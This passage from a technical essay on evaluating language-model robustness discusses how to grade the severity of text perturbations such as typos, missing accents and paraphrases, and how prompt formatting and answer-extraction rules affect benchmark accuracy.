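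The passage may still be easier for a model, because long texts repeat information, while a short question often depends on every word. The same edit rate can therefore be more severe for either the passage or the question, so a tester should report the number of edits as well as the rate.

An edit rate also gives every word equal weight. Misspelling four of the seven words in "The museum is now open on Sundays" gives "Teh musuem is now opne on Sudnays", from which any reader can recover the original. Changing only "now" to "not" reverses the meaning. In word-based attacks, the size of a change is usually the number of words changed, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found that this number did not predict whether readers gave the changed text its original label.

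Edit distance does no better here. The four typos have a distance of 8, because undoing each swap takes two operations, while changing "now" to "not" has a distance of 1. A good paraphrase such as "You can now visit the museum on Sundays" has a larger distance than either. Edit distance can rank texts within one kind of change, such as one typo against five, but it ranks paraphrases among the most severe changes.

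Another option is to count how many of the model's tokens change. This is closer to what the model receives, but tokenizers split the same typo differently, so models with different tokenizers would not be graded on the same scale. Retokenization can also change nearly every token without changing the text. Token counts are more useful for explaining a failure than for grading the test.

### Similarity, legibility and frequency

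Severity can also be defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between an encoder's vectors for the original and changed text. This works for any kind of change, including paraphrase, and gives a continuous number. But the number depends on the encoder and the length of the text, and the encoder can miss a negation. The typos that the test is meant to grade may also make the encoder's vectors unreliable. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 for Brittlebench, but that average pools very different changes, from blank lines around a prompt to typos in about half the words, so it doesn't show which changes are more severe.

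Legibility is a more direct measure for damaged words. Readers see an altered word and write down what they think the original was, and the share who get it right is the word's recovery rate. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) studies a version of this task for language models, Adversarial Word Recovery, which extends spellchecking to words that someone may have altered on purpose. Its dataset covers nine published attack strategies.

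Their aim is to separate a model's ability to recover a word from its damaged form from its ability to guess the word from the surrounding text. The distinction also matters when people do the grading. Nobody could be sure what "b_t" stands for on its own, but most readers would correctly complete "the b_t hung upside down in the cave". A tester therefore has to say whether readers saw the whole sentence or only the word.

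Moffett and Dhingra also trained a small version of ByT5 to recover words altered with look-alike characters, and used it to mitigate the attacks. This supports the idea that recovery affects robustness and is more than a convenient measure. In earlier work on look-alike characters, *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), Seth, Stureborg and colleagues collected human judgements of how legible altered words were and trained models to predict those judgements.

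Grading a whole text requires combining the recovery rates of its altered words. If readers recover each altered word 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, they recover both altered words in the 20-word question 90 percent of the time and all 20 altered words in the passage 36 percent of the time. Few tasks depend on every word, so the 36 percent figure probably overstates the damage to the passage.

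A legibility scale also works only for changes that damage words. It can't grade synonym swaps or paraphrases, because even a bad paraphrase is made of legible words. It also misses typos that produce another real word, such as "moon" for "noon".

A fourth idea is to grade a change by how often it occurs in real text, so that common errors count as mild and rare ones as severe. Missing accents in a French message would be mild, and a Cyrillic letter inside an English word would be severe. But this method would count both "its" for "it's" and "can" for "can't" as mild, because both errors are common, even though the second reverses the meaning of a sentence.

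Frequency also varies between groups and settings. Yu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by van Compernolle that found sociolinguistic variation in who kept or dropped accent marks on a French dating site. A tester can use frequency to decide which levels are realistic for a given set of users, but frequency doesn't measure how much a text differs from the original.

### Ranking kinds of change

Instead of counting edits, a tester can rank the kinds of change. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, define five levels, in order of what they call increasing semantic distance from the original:

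| Level | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Character | typos, spacing, punctuation |
| 2 | Word | synonym substitution |
| 3 | Syntax | passive voice, reordered clauses |
| 4 | Paraphrase | full rewrite with the same meaning |
| 5 | Rambling | irrelevant context added |

Huot and colleagues used the levels to test routers, programs that select which of several language models answers a query. A stable router sends a reworded query to the same model as the original. For each query, they generated one changed version per level and measured the share that went to the same model as the original.

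Stability stayed roughly flat across the five levels, whereas it should fall from level 1 to level 5 if the levels were a severity scale. On RouterBench, a set of queries with scores for 11 models, the stability of a router based on a prompted language model ranged from 58.9 percent of queries for paraphrase to 61.7 percent for syntax. With a smaller and more varied set of models to choose from, it ranged from 66.3 percent for paraphrase to 74.4 percent for word changes. Each of the other routers was also about equally stable at all five levels.

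Huot and colleagues conclude that routers are no more sensitive to a full paraphrase than to a typo, but the levels may not be ordered by severity. A typo in a key word can change a question more than a careful paraphrase does, and a rambling version can contain the original question word for word. The levels describe kinds of change, and a tester can apply each kind lightly or heavily.

The prompted router sent about 40 percent of queries to a different model after any kind of change, even a typo. Some of this instability may come from variation in the router's decisions between runs, which would make it look unstable at every level of severity. Sending it the identical query twice would be a useful control.

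These levels are useful as categories in a table of results, but averaging over them, or reporting the highest level that a model passes, would wrongly treat them as steps on a scale.

### Nested levels in the French benchmark

Yu and colleagues built their French benchmark around severity levels, and it is a good example of an edit rate used carefully. It covers seven tasks: rating reviews, inference, reading comprehension, choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, mathematics, moral judgement, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For each task, they selected 200 questions for dropped apostrophes, another 200 for dropped accents and another 200 for keyboard typos. Each question has an original, a low-severity and a high-severity version, which gives 4,200 triplets and 12,600 inputs.

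The target is to change 5 percent of words at the low level and 10 percent at the high level. For apostrophes, the targets are 2.5 and 5 percent, because fewer French words contain one. The rates achieved were close to the targets, at 2.50 and 5.10 percent for apostrophes, 4.99 and 9.96 percent for accents, and 5.00 and 10.14 percent for typos.

The levels are nested, so the high version keeps every edit in the low version and adds at least one more. For example, the low version of a question about group theory has "sous-groume" for "sous-groupe" (subgroup). The high version keeps that typo and adds "touq" for "tous" (all) and "cosfts" for "cosets".

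#### Why nesting helps

With nested edits, the high version of a question keeps every misspelling from the low version and adds more, so any difference in results between the levels comes from the added edits. If the program drew the edits for each level separately, the low version might misspell the most important word, while the high version misspells three unimportant ones. A model could then fail the low version and pass the high one because of which words the program happened to pick.

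Nesting also reduces the work of auditing. Any edit that changes the correct answer at the low level is still present at the high level, so a rater who approves the high version would nearly always approve the low one too. Raters can therefore start with the highest level.

Nesting the levels doesn't guarantee that more edits do more harm. An added typo can turn a wrong answer back into a right one, and Gemma 3 27B lost less accuracy under high-level typos than under low-level ones. Nesting also requires text with enough words to edit. Yu and colleagues left out questions that couldn't support two levels, so the shortest questions are probably underrepresented.

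#### The checks

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, screened every triplet for changes that affected the task. Three reviewers with at least upper-intermediate French then judged 210 randomly chosen triplets, along with 26 for which Gemini had reported a failure or given an invalid reply. They rated the low and high versions separately. A misspelling that a reader could recover from did not count as a failure.

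Yu and colleagues replaced only four triplets, three after a majority of reviewers objected and one because of a problem with the source question. The reviewers were unanimous on 98.3 percent of the versions in the random sample. The rate rose to 100 percent after the researchers clarified the guidelines, but the first figure is the better measure of independent agreement.

#### Accuracy and probabilities

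The software chose the answer code, such as "A)" or "B)", to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than asking the model to write out an answer. These probabilities can show that an edit has made an answer less likely even when the model still chooses it.

Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences from a perfect answer of 1, 0 and 0, so it is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If a typo changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model still picks the first option, but the score rises to 0.38, which is worse. Yu and colleagues also report the negative log-likelihood, which is the surprisal of the correct option, averaged over questions. In this example, the surprisal rises from 0.36 to 0.69.

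Here are the results on the 3,360 test questions. They kept the other 840 for fitting a correction described below.

| Model | Accuracy drop, low | Accuracy drop, high | Brier, original | Brier, low | Brier, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.370 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.314 | 0.318 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.276 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.597 | 0.603 | 0.608 |
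| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.399 | 0.407 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.368 | 0.377 | 0.379 |

The spelling checker partly repaired the high-level accuracy drops, which ranged from 0.63 to 1.79 points. For every model, accuracy and both probability scores got worse from the original to the low level and again from low to high. This consistency is more convincing than the individual figures. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the twelve accuracy drops were statistically significant, those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B at the high level. Ten of the 24 changes in the two probability scores were significant, all for Qwen models.

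Within each family, larger models lost less accuracy at the high severity level, but their probabilities worsened at least as much. The negative log-likelihood rose by 0.018 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.023 for Qwen3-32B. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have judged the larger model steadier.

Severity also depended on the model's confidence before the edit. Yu and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly by the gap between its two most probable options. The quarter with the smallest gaps had the most flips at both levels. The same edit can therefore flip one answer but not another, depending on the gap, so a grade based on the text alone will not predict individual flips.

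A model's confidence in its answers can also become less reliable. When Qwen3-14B gave its answer a probability between 40 and 50 percent, it was right 51 percent of the time on the originals and 34 percent at the high level. Overall calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, did not worsen steadily as the level rose. Yu and colleagues improved calibration with temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by one fixed number before converting them to probabilities. They fitted the number on original questions, and it still worked on the edited ones. For Gemma 3 27B at the high level, the scaling lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.897 to 0.605 without changing any answers.

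### Whether equal strength is equal severity

The high level for accents and the high level for typos both change about 10 percent of words. If the edit rate measured severity, they should do similar damage. Yu and colleagues publish results for each task, and averaging over the seven tasks gives these accuracy drops at the high level for four of the models:

| Model | Apostrophes (5%) | Accents (10%) | Typos (10%) |
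|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

Qwen3-8B lost about six times as much accuracy from typos as from dropped accents at the same edit rate. Each kind of change was tested on different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. French speakers often leave out accents, so the models have probably seen many words without them and few typos like "cosfts". The differences between the first two columns mean very little, since 0.7 points is only eight questions out of 1,120.

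Image tests have the same problem, because fog at level 3 may not be as hard as blur at level 3. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's errors on each corruption by those of an older network, AlexNet, to adjust for this.

#### Brittlebench's intensity experiment

Two tests of "typos" can differ widely in severity. By default, Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, gives each word a 50 percent chance of a typo, about five times the French benchmark's high level. The chance is 30 percent for word splits and merges, and padding adds five characters at each end of the prompt.

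In a separate experiment, they varied the number of typos or padding characters in each prompt. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and combined the results across benchmarks. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. Padding had a less regular effect. Extra spaces and blank lines did little, with accuracy sometimes drifting up or down, while large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops.

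The contrast makes sense because each additional typo removes some information from the question, while even twenty quotation marks around it remove none. Both people and models should eventually struggle as typos accumulate. The number of quotation marks reasonably describes the amount of padding, but there is no reason a model's errors should rise with it.

As typos accumulate, more questions may lose their correct answer, which would lower the typo curve even for a perfect reader. Romanou and colleagues report only an overall rate of valid edits, not a rate for each intensity, so readers can't separate this effect from the model's difficulty with typos.

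The severity of two kinds of change combined is not the sum of their separate severities. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than either change alone. The order of the changes also affected the result.

#### One strength setting for six kinds of change

The clearest test of equal strength comes from Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, who applied six kinds of change with a single strength parameter, p. They used 300 passages from Wikipedia and small models, mainly GPT-2. The parameter has the same name throughout but counts different things:

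- For random characters and keyboard typos, p is the chance of changing each character.
- For random tokens, it is the chance of replacing each token.
- For random words and synonyms, it applies to words.
- For shuffling, it is the share of the text inside one window whose tokens the program puts in random order.

The table gives two measures for GPT-2. Output divergence is the edit distance between the texts the model generated from the clean and changed inputs, divided by the length of the longer text, so 0 means the texts are identical. Surprisal is averaged per token and was 3.92 on clean text.

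| Change | Divergence, 5% | Divergence, 30% | Divergence, 50% | Surprisal, 5% | Surprisal, 30% | Surprisal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
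| Shuffling | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

Randomly changing 5 percent of characters affected the output two and a half times as much as randomly changing 5 percent of words. Much of that gap is probably because one rate is per character and the other is per word. If each character has a 5 percent chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent chance of being damaged. If each character has a 30 percent chance, the word's chance is 83 percent. So the 5 percent setting for characters is closer to the 30 percent setting for words than to the 5 percent one, and their divergences, 0.54 and 0.57, are close too.

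Even in matching units, the two measures would rank the changes differently. At 30 percent, random characters have the highest divergence and random tokens the highest surprisal. For random characters and typos, surprisal is lower at 50 percent than at 30, so by that measure the more heavily damaged text would count as less severe. This is probably because badly scrambled text splits into many one-character tokens, each of which is easier to predict than a whole random word. A severity ranking based on a model's reaction therefore depends on which reaction is measured.

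Chan and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing replacement tokens for the same positions. HotFlip used the model's gradients to find damaging tokens, while the control used random ones. At a 30 percent edit rate, GPT-2's surprisal was 11.03 with HotFlip and 8.52 with random tokens. HotFlip did more damage in all six models at both edit rates tested. Since both methods edited the same positions, the whole difference came from the choice of tokens.

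The effect sizes won't carry over to current systems, because these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and the passages have no right answers. The problem of units still applies, because it comes from how p is defined.

Two changes of equal strength are therefore equally severe only when the kind of change, the unit, the way of choosing edits and the sort of text are all the same. Levels are useful when these conditions hold, as the French benchmark shows. Across different kinds of change, the same percentage is a poor guide to relative severity.

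### What the results can show when some labels have changed

A stronger change to a text is more likely to change some of the correct answers. A tester who knows roughly how many changed, but not which ones, can still work out limits on the model's number of errors by counting.

Among the items in a two-label task that the model answered correctly on the clean input, let f be the share whose answer flips after the change, and u the share whose correct label really changes. Let b be the share where both happen, so that the model was right to flip.

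The flips on unchanged labels are real errors, and their share is f − b. The items whose label changed while the model kept its old answer are errors too, with a share of u − b. Adding them gives

total error = f + u − 2b

The overlap b can't be larger than f or u, and it can't be smaller than f + u − 1, because the shares have to fit into 100 percent of the items. Substituting the largest and smallest possible values of b gives the limits:

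max(0, f − u) ≤ flips on unchanged labels ≤ min(f, 1 − u)

|f − u| ≤ total error ≤ min(f + u, 2 − f − u)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers flip and 150 labels change, so f = 0.20 and u = 0.15. In the best case for the model, all 150 changed labels are among the flips. The other 50 flips are its only errors, so the rate of wrong flips and the total error rate are both 5 percent. In the worst case, the two groups don't overlap. All 200 flips are then errors (20 percent), and the model also misses the 150 changed labels, which brings the total error rate to 35 percent.

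With a measured flip rate of 20 percent, the total error could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 35 percent. The range is wide because 15 percent is a large share of changed labels, though it is lower than the share estimated earlier for the nine synonym attacks. With u = 0.01, the total error would be between 19 and 21 percent.

Having people read the flipped items is a better way to narrow the range than assuming that flips and label changes are independent. Independence would give b = 0.03 and a total error of 29 percent, but the overlap is probably larger and the error lower, because a competent model should flip more often when the label has changed. If the readers find that 80 of the 200 flips had a changed label, then b = 0.08, flips on unchanged labels are 12 percent and the total error is 19 percent.

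Readers estimate u from a sample, so u also has a margin of error. If u could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20, the total error could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. With more than two labels, a model can change its prediction when the correct label changes and still be wrong, but the limits on total error stay the same as long as f + u is no more than 1.

### Reporting edit rate and label retention together

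A test can report two numbers at each severity level, because no single scale measures both how much the program changed the text and what the change meant to a reader. Reporting the edit rate makes the test repeatable. Label retention, the share of changed texts to which readers still give the original label, shows whether the test is still fair.

A tester could proceed like this:

1. Choose one kind of change, one unit and several nested levels, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of eligible words.
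2. Generate the texts and record the edits actually made, both as a rate and as an average number per text.
3. Have readers label a random sample from each level and from the clean texts, as in the audit described earlier.
4. Before running any model, set a rule for the highest level that counts, such as the last one where retention is within 5 points of the clean texts.
5. Run the models, and report accuracy next to both numbers at every level.

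Here is an invented example with 40-word texts:

| Edit rate | Edits per text | Label retention | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | 2 | 96% | 88% |
| 10% | 4 | 95% | 85% |
| 20% | 8 | 89% | 78% |
| 40% | 16 | 73% | 60% |

Under the 5-point rule, the test stops at 10 percent, and the main result is an accuracy drop of 5 points. At 20 percent, accuracy drops by 12 points, but retention has fallen by 8, so changed labels could account for most of the drop. The tester can still publish results for higher levels, using the limits derived above instead of a single error rate.

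Setting the rule in advance matters because the choice of level largely determines the reported result. Someone who wants to show that the model is fragile would report the 30-point drop at 40 percent, while someone selling the model would report the 2-point drop at 5 percent.

The sample has to be large enough for the tolerance in the stopping rule. With 200 texts per level, a retention figure near 95 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so if the tolerance were much smaller than 5 points, chance would partly determine the stopping level.

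Label retention also makes it fairer to compare different kinds of change. If typos in 40 percent of words and synonym swaps in 10 percent both leave retention at 95 percent, the two are about equally hard for readers, and it makes sense to compare a model's accuracy on them. This match holds only for the task on which retention was measured.

The scheme doesn't suit every family. Padding leaves retention at 100 percent no matter how much is added, so the tester can report only the amount added. Dialect should not be graded on this scale, since a high density of dialect features isn't damage.

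#### What is established and what is proposed

Several parts of this are already common practice. Typo studies often use several edit rates, and many studies have people check a sample. Yu and colleagues nested their edit rates and reported the rates they achieved. Morris and colleagues used readers' ratings to choose a similarity cut-off, which is close to the stopping rule. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured label retention over a range of edit rates, but only for texts that had already fooled a classifier, so it can't be compared with ordinary accuracy.

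*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a computed "perturbation degree" to control whether a changed text is a valid test item. This suits large automatic evaluations because nobody has to read every text. But how well it keeps labels correct depends on how closely the degree matches readers' judgments, and for word changes the evidence of a match is poor.

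Three of the practices described here are proposals: reporting retention beside the edit rate at every level, fixing the stopping level from readers' answers before any model runs, and matching different kinds of change by retention. They need more human labelling than most robustness studies use. The example above would need 1,000 texts labelled by one reader each, and a second reader would double the number of labels.

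## Prompt format and its effect on measured accuracy

Changing the prompt format rarely changes the correct answer, but it can make scores hard to interpret. When a new layout lowers a model's score, the model may have chosen a different answer, or it may have given the right answer in a form that the scoring software couldn't read.

### The parts of a multiple-choice prompt

This short prompt has one worked example followed by the question that the model has to answer:

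```
Choose the correct option. Reply with the letter only.

Question: Which animal is a mammal?
A. trout
B. bat
Answer: B

Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

Here is an equivalent version:

```
Choose the correct option. Reply "the answer is X", where X is its number.
#
QUESTION - Which animal is a mammal? (1) trout (2) bat ANSWER - the answer is 2
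#
QUESTION - Which gas do plants take in to make sugar? (1) carbon dioxide (2) oxygen ANSWER -
```

They differ in seven ways:

| Part | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after a field's name | colon | dash |
| Casing | Question | QUESTION |
| Spacing between fields | new line | single space |
| Option labels | A. and B. | (1) and (2) |
| Option order | oxygen first | carbon dioxide first |
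| Example delimiter | blank line | # |
| Output instruction | the letter only | "the answer is X" |

The correct reply has also changed, from "B" to "the answer is 1". The scoring software must account for this, because a scoring error would look the same as the model being sensitive to format.

Small changes to the output instruction can greatly change the form of the reply. *ABCD* (2026) took an instruction to finish with "the answer is $X", replaced "$X" with "$OPTION", and added a sentence telling the model not to write the option letter. Models then wrote the option's text instead. Software that looks only for a letter would miss these answers.

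### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known measurement of format effects. Its program, FormatSpread, searches a set of equivalent prompt formats for those that give the highest and lowest accuracy.

1. Split the task's original format into fields. Each field has a name, a separator and a slot for text, so "Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>" has two fields joined by " || ".
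2. List the permitted separators, spaces and casings. For lists of options, also list the numbering styles, such as letters or Roman numerals, and the brackets around them.
3. Build new formats from these values. A set of rules, called a grammar, keeps the field names and their order fixed. It also excludes odd layouts, such as a line break inside a field when the fields themselves share a line.
4. Draw a random sample of formats, and apply each one to the worked examples as well as the question.
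5. Use half of the testing budget to look for the best format and the other half to look for the worst.
6. Report the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

Testing every format on every question would take a lot of compute, so step 5 uses Thompson sampling. If the model has answered S of N questions correctly with a format, the program describes that format's likely accuracy with a Beta distribution whose parameters are α + S and β + N − S, where α and β encode a starting guess. In each round, the program draws a random number from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on 20 more questions. A format with 14 of 20 correct will usually get a higher draw than one with 9 of 20, but the program still tests the weaker one occasionally in case its low score was due to chance. To find the worst format, the program picks the lowest draw instead.

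With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, this method estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value. Dividing the budget evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

#### What it found

Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. The 76-point figure is widely quoted, but the paper also reports a gap of 87.6 points for a compressed version of Llama 2 70B, tested on one task with 320 formats. Adding formats to a sample can increase the gap but not reduce it, so reports should give the number of formats tested.

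Single edits could have large effects:

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Number the sentences with letters instead of Roman numerals | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Write "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

In the first task, the model sorted passages into four types of stereotype. Random guessing would get about 25 percent right, so a model that scores 4.3 percent must be systematically choosing wrong labels. For example, it might be giving nearly every passage the same rare label.

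Good formats were hard to predict. Casing had almost no consistent effect across formats, although it mattered in particular cases. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work as well for another, so the choice of format could change which model scored higher. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, their order reversed, again by at least 2 points, under another format 14 percent of the time.

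Sclar and colleagues also took sequences of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the sequence. It did in about 33 percent of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. This is why FormatSpread samples formats widely instead of trying to improve a single format step by step. Some of the apparent randomness may be noise, since each accuracy was measured on only 250 questions.

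### One character between examples

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character between worked examples. It tested 30 delimiters, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. One of these, CommonsenseQA, tests everyday knowledge. The spreads, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
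|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The larger Llama model was no steadier overall than the smaller one. Some of the spreads come mostly from one or two delimiters. Gemma scored 65.0 percent on CommonsenseQA with a question mark between examples, and between 79.0 and 81.4 percent with each of the other 29 delimiters. GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, but this falls to 17.6 without the question mark and the colon.

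In Su and colleagues' published MMLU scores, when the three smaller models all use the same delimiter, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters and Gemma with the other five, including the line break. Llama never leads, so this comparison doesn't support the paper's claim that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead.

The evaluation may also have made the models unusually fragile, because it put no space before the answer. Llama 3.1 8B got only 52.0 percent on MMLU even with its best delimiter.

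One proposed fix is to add a line to the prompt specifying which character separates the examples. This raised average accuracy for all three models tested on all three benchmarks, including a gain of 27.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA. (The summary table swaps the MMLU rows with and without the fix, but the detailed results show gains there too.) However, the fix did not reliably make accuracy less dependent on the delimiter. The spread in accuracy across delimiters narrowed in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and widened in four. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29.1 to 46.4 points because accuracy rose far more with some delimiters than with others.

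### Separating accuracy from readability

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) varies the "wrapper", the template around a question that specifies how the model should lay out its answer. The five wrappers required a plain answer, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between explicit markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks five times under every wrapper, producing 140,000 outputs.

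For each model and benchmark, Mehta calculated two ranges. The Format Sensitivity Index is the highest accuracy minus the lowest over the five wrappers. The Parseability Sensitivity Index is the same difference for the share of outputs from which the software could extract an answer. These are the averages over the seven benchmarks, in points:

| Model | Accuracy range | Parseability range |
|---|---|---|
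| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4's accuracy of 0.7 percent under the JSON wrapper mostly reflects formatting errors. The wrapper included an instruction not to use markdown, a set of symbols for formatting text, but 85.3 percent of Phi-4's outputs began with the markdown symbols that mark a block of code. The software could read only 2.8 percent of the outputs and scored the rest as wrong. That is a real fault in a product that feeds the output straight into another program, but the score is almost no help in judging whether Phi-4 could answer the questions correctly.

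Mehta supports this explanation with a regression, in which accuracy rises by 0.82 points for each point of parseability. Most of that relationship follows from the scoring rule, because

accuracy = share of readable outputs × accuracy among readable outputs

If a model is right about 82 percent of the time when the software can read its answer, we would expect a slope of about 0.82. The regression therefore shows how much unreadable outputs lower measured accuracy, but it is not independent evidence about why scores change.

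The study also stopped every output after 24 tokens, or about 18 English words, which is very little for a model told to reason before it answers. Some of the unreadable outputs may have been answers that the limit cut off.

### The case that rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from how answers were scored. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that varied the instruction wording, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. They scored the results both by conventional rules and with an LLM judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply.

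On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 scored between 25 and 90 percent under the conventional rule, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the judge's range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.) The ranking of four open models also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the choice of template could still change the ranking.

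An LLM judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional software recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's.

#### What the human annotators found

Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The last column below shows the percentage of questions for which the verdict, right or wrong, was the same under every template.

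| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict for all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |

Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates hardly matter. But on 27 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those from GPQA, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. People had read the answers, so a rigid extraction rule can't have caused these changes.

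Both readings fit the data. If each of the 12 templates independently produced an unusual verdict on 2.6 percent of questions, about 27 percent of questions would be affected by at least one template. Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out and keep the average score steady. The reassuring conclusion mostly holds for a developer comparing two models' averages, but not for someone who needs a particular answer to be dependable.

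### Evidence that doesn't depend on extraction

Software can also score a multiple-choice question by taking the model's most probable option as its answer, as in the French benchmark. Every question then gets a valid answer, so the result can't depend on an extraction rule.

Sclar and colleagues used probability scoring for most of their results, including the 76-point spread. They also tested text matching, which counts an output as correct only if it begins with the expected answer. A single format edit changed accuracy by at least 5 points in 24 percent of cases under text matching and 11 percent under probability scoring. Much of that difference probably comes from outputs that didn't give the answer in the expected form, but format still had a substantial effect under probability scoring. The largest GPT-3.5 spread, 56 points, is less reliable because the researchers couldn't see all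 of that model's probabilities and had to use text matching.

Hua and colleagues also used probability scoring as their conventional rule for multiple-choice questions. Their most dramatic results, such as Gemma's range of 25 to 90 percent, must therefore come from the probabilities, not from software misreading a correct answer.

Probability scoring can also be unreliable when a template leads a model to begin its reply with words such as "The correct answer is". The letters A to D then have very low probabilities as the first word, and their ranking may have little to do with the letter the model would eventually write. Something like this seems to have happened with Gemma, because the judge scored its written answers as nearly equally accurate under every template.

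This objection applies less to FormatSpread, where each prompt contained at least one worked example with the answer immediately after the separator, so the model had been shown to answer at the position where the software measured its probabilities. Su and colleagues also gave worked examples and seem to have used probabilities for the open models. But they put everything into a chat message, and a chat model may still start with a phrase before giving its answer. They scored GPT-4o's written answers with a pattern-matching rule, after the original rule failed to read them correctly.

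The probability results are good evidence that format changed the choices of some older models, but weaker evidence about how often a current chat model would write a different answer, which can only be measured by reading the answers.

### When better formatting looks like a better model

The rule used to extract a model's answer from its output can be too strict or too loose. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an audio model answered 1,319 maths questions with a bare letter, never in the required box. A fallback rule read every letter correctly, but a rule that accepted only boxed answers would have scored the model at zero. A loose rule can pick up text that isn't an answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) estimates how much of the gain from a training method came from better answer formatting. For one set of outputs, the estimate was 88 percent with a fixed extraction rule and 55 percent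 with a more permissive one, which could accept whatever followed an equals sign.

A placeholder in the instruction can also lower measured accuracy. If the prompt asks for "the answer is X", a model may copy the X literally and give no answer. Any change that stops the copying will raise the score, even if the model is no better at the questions.

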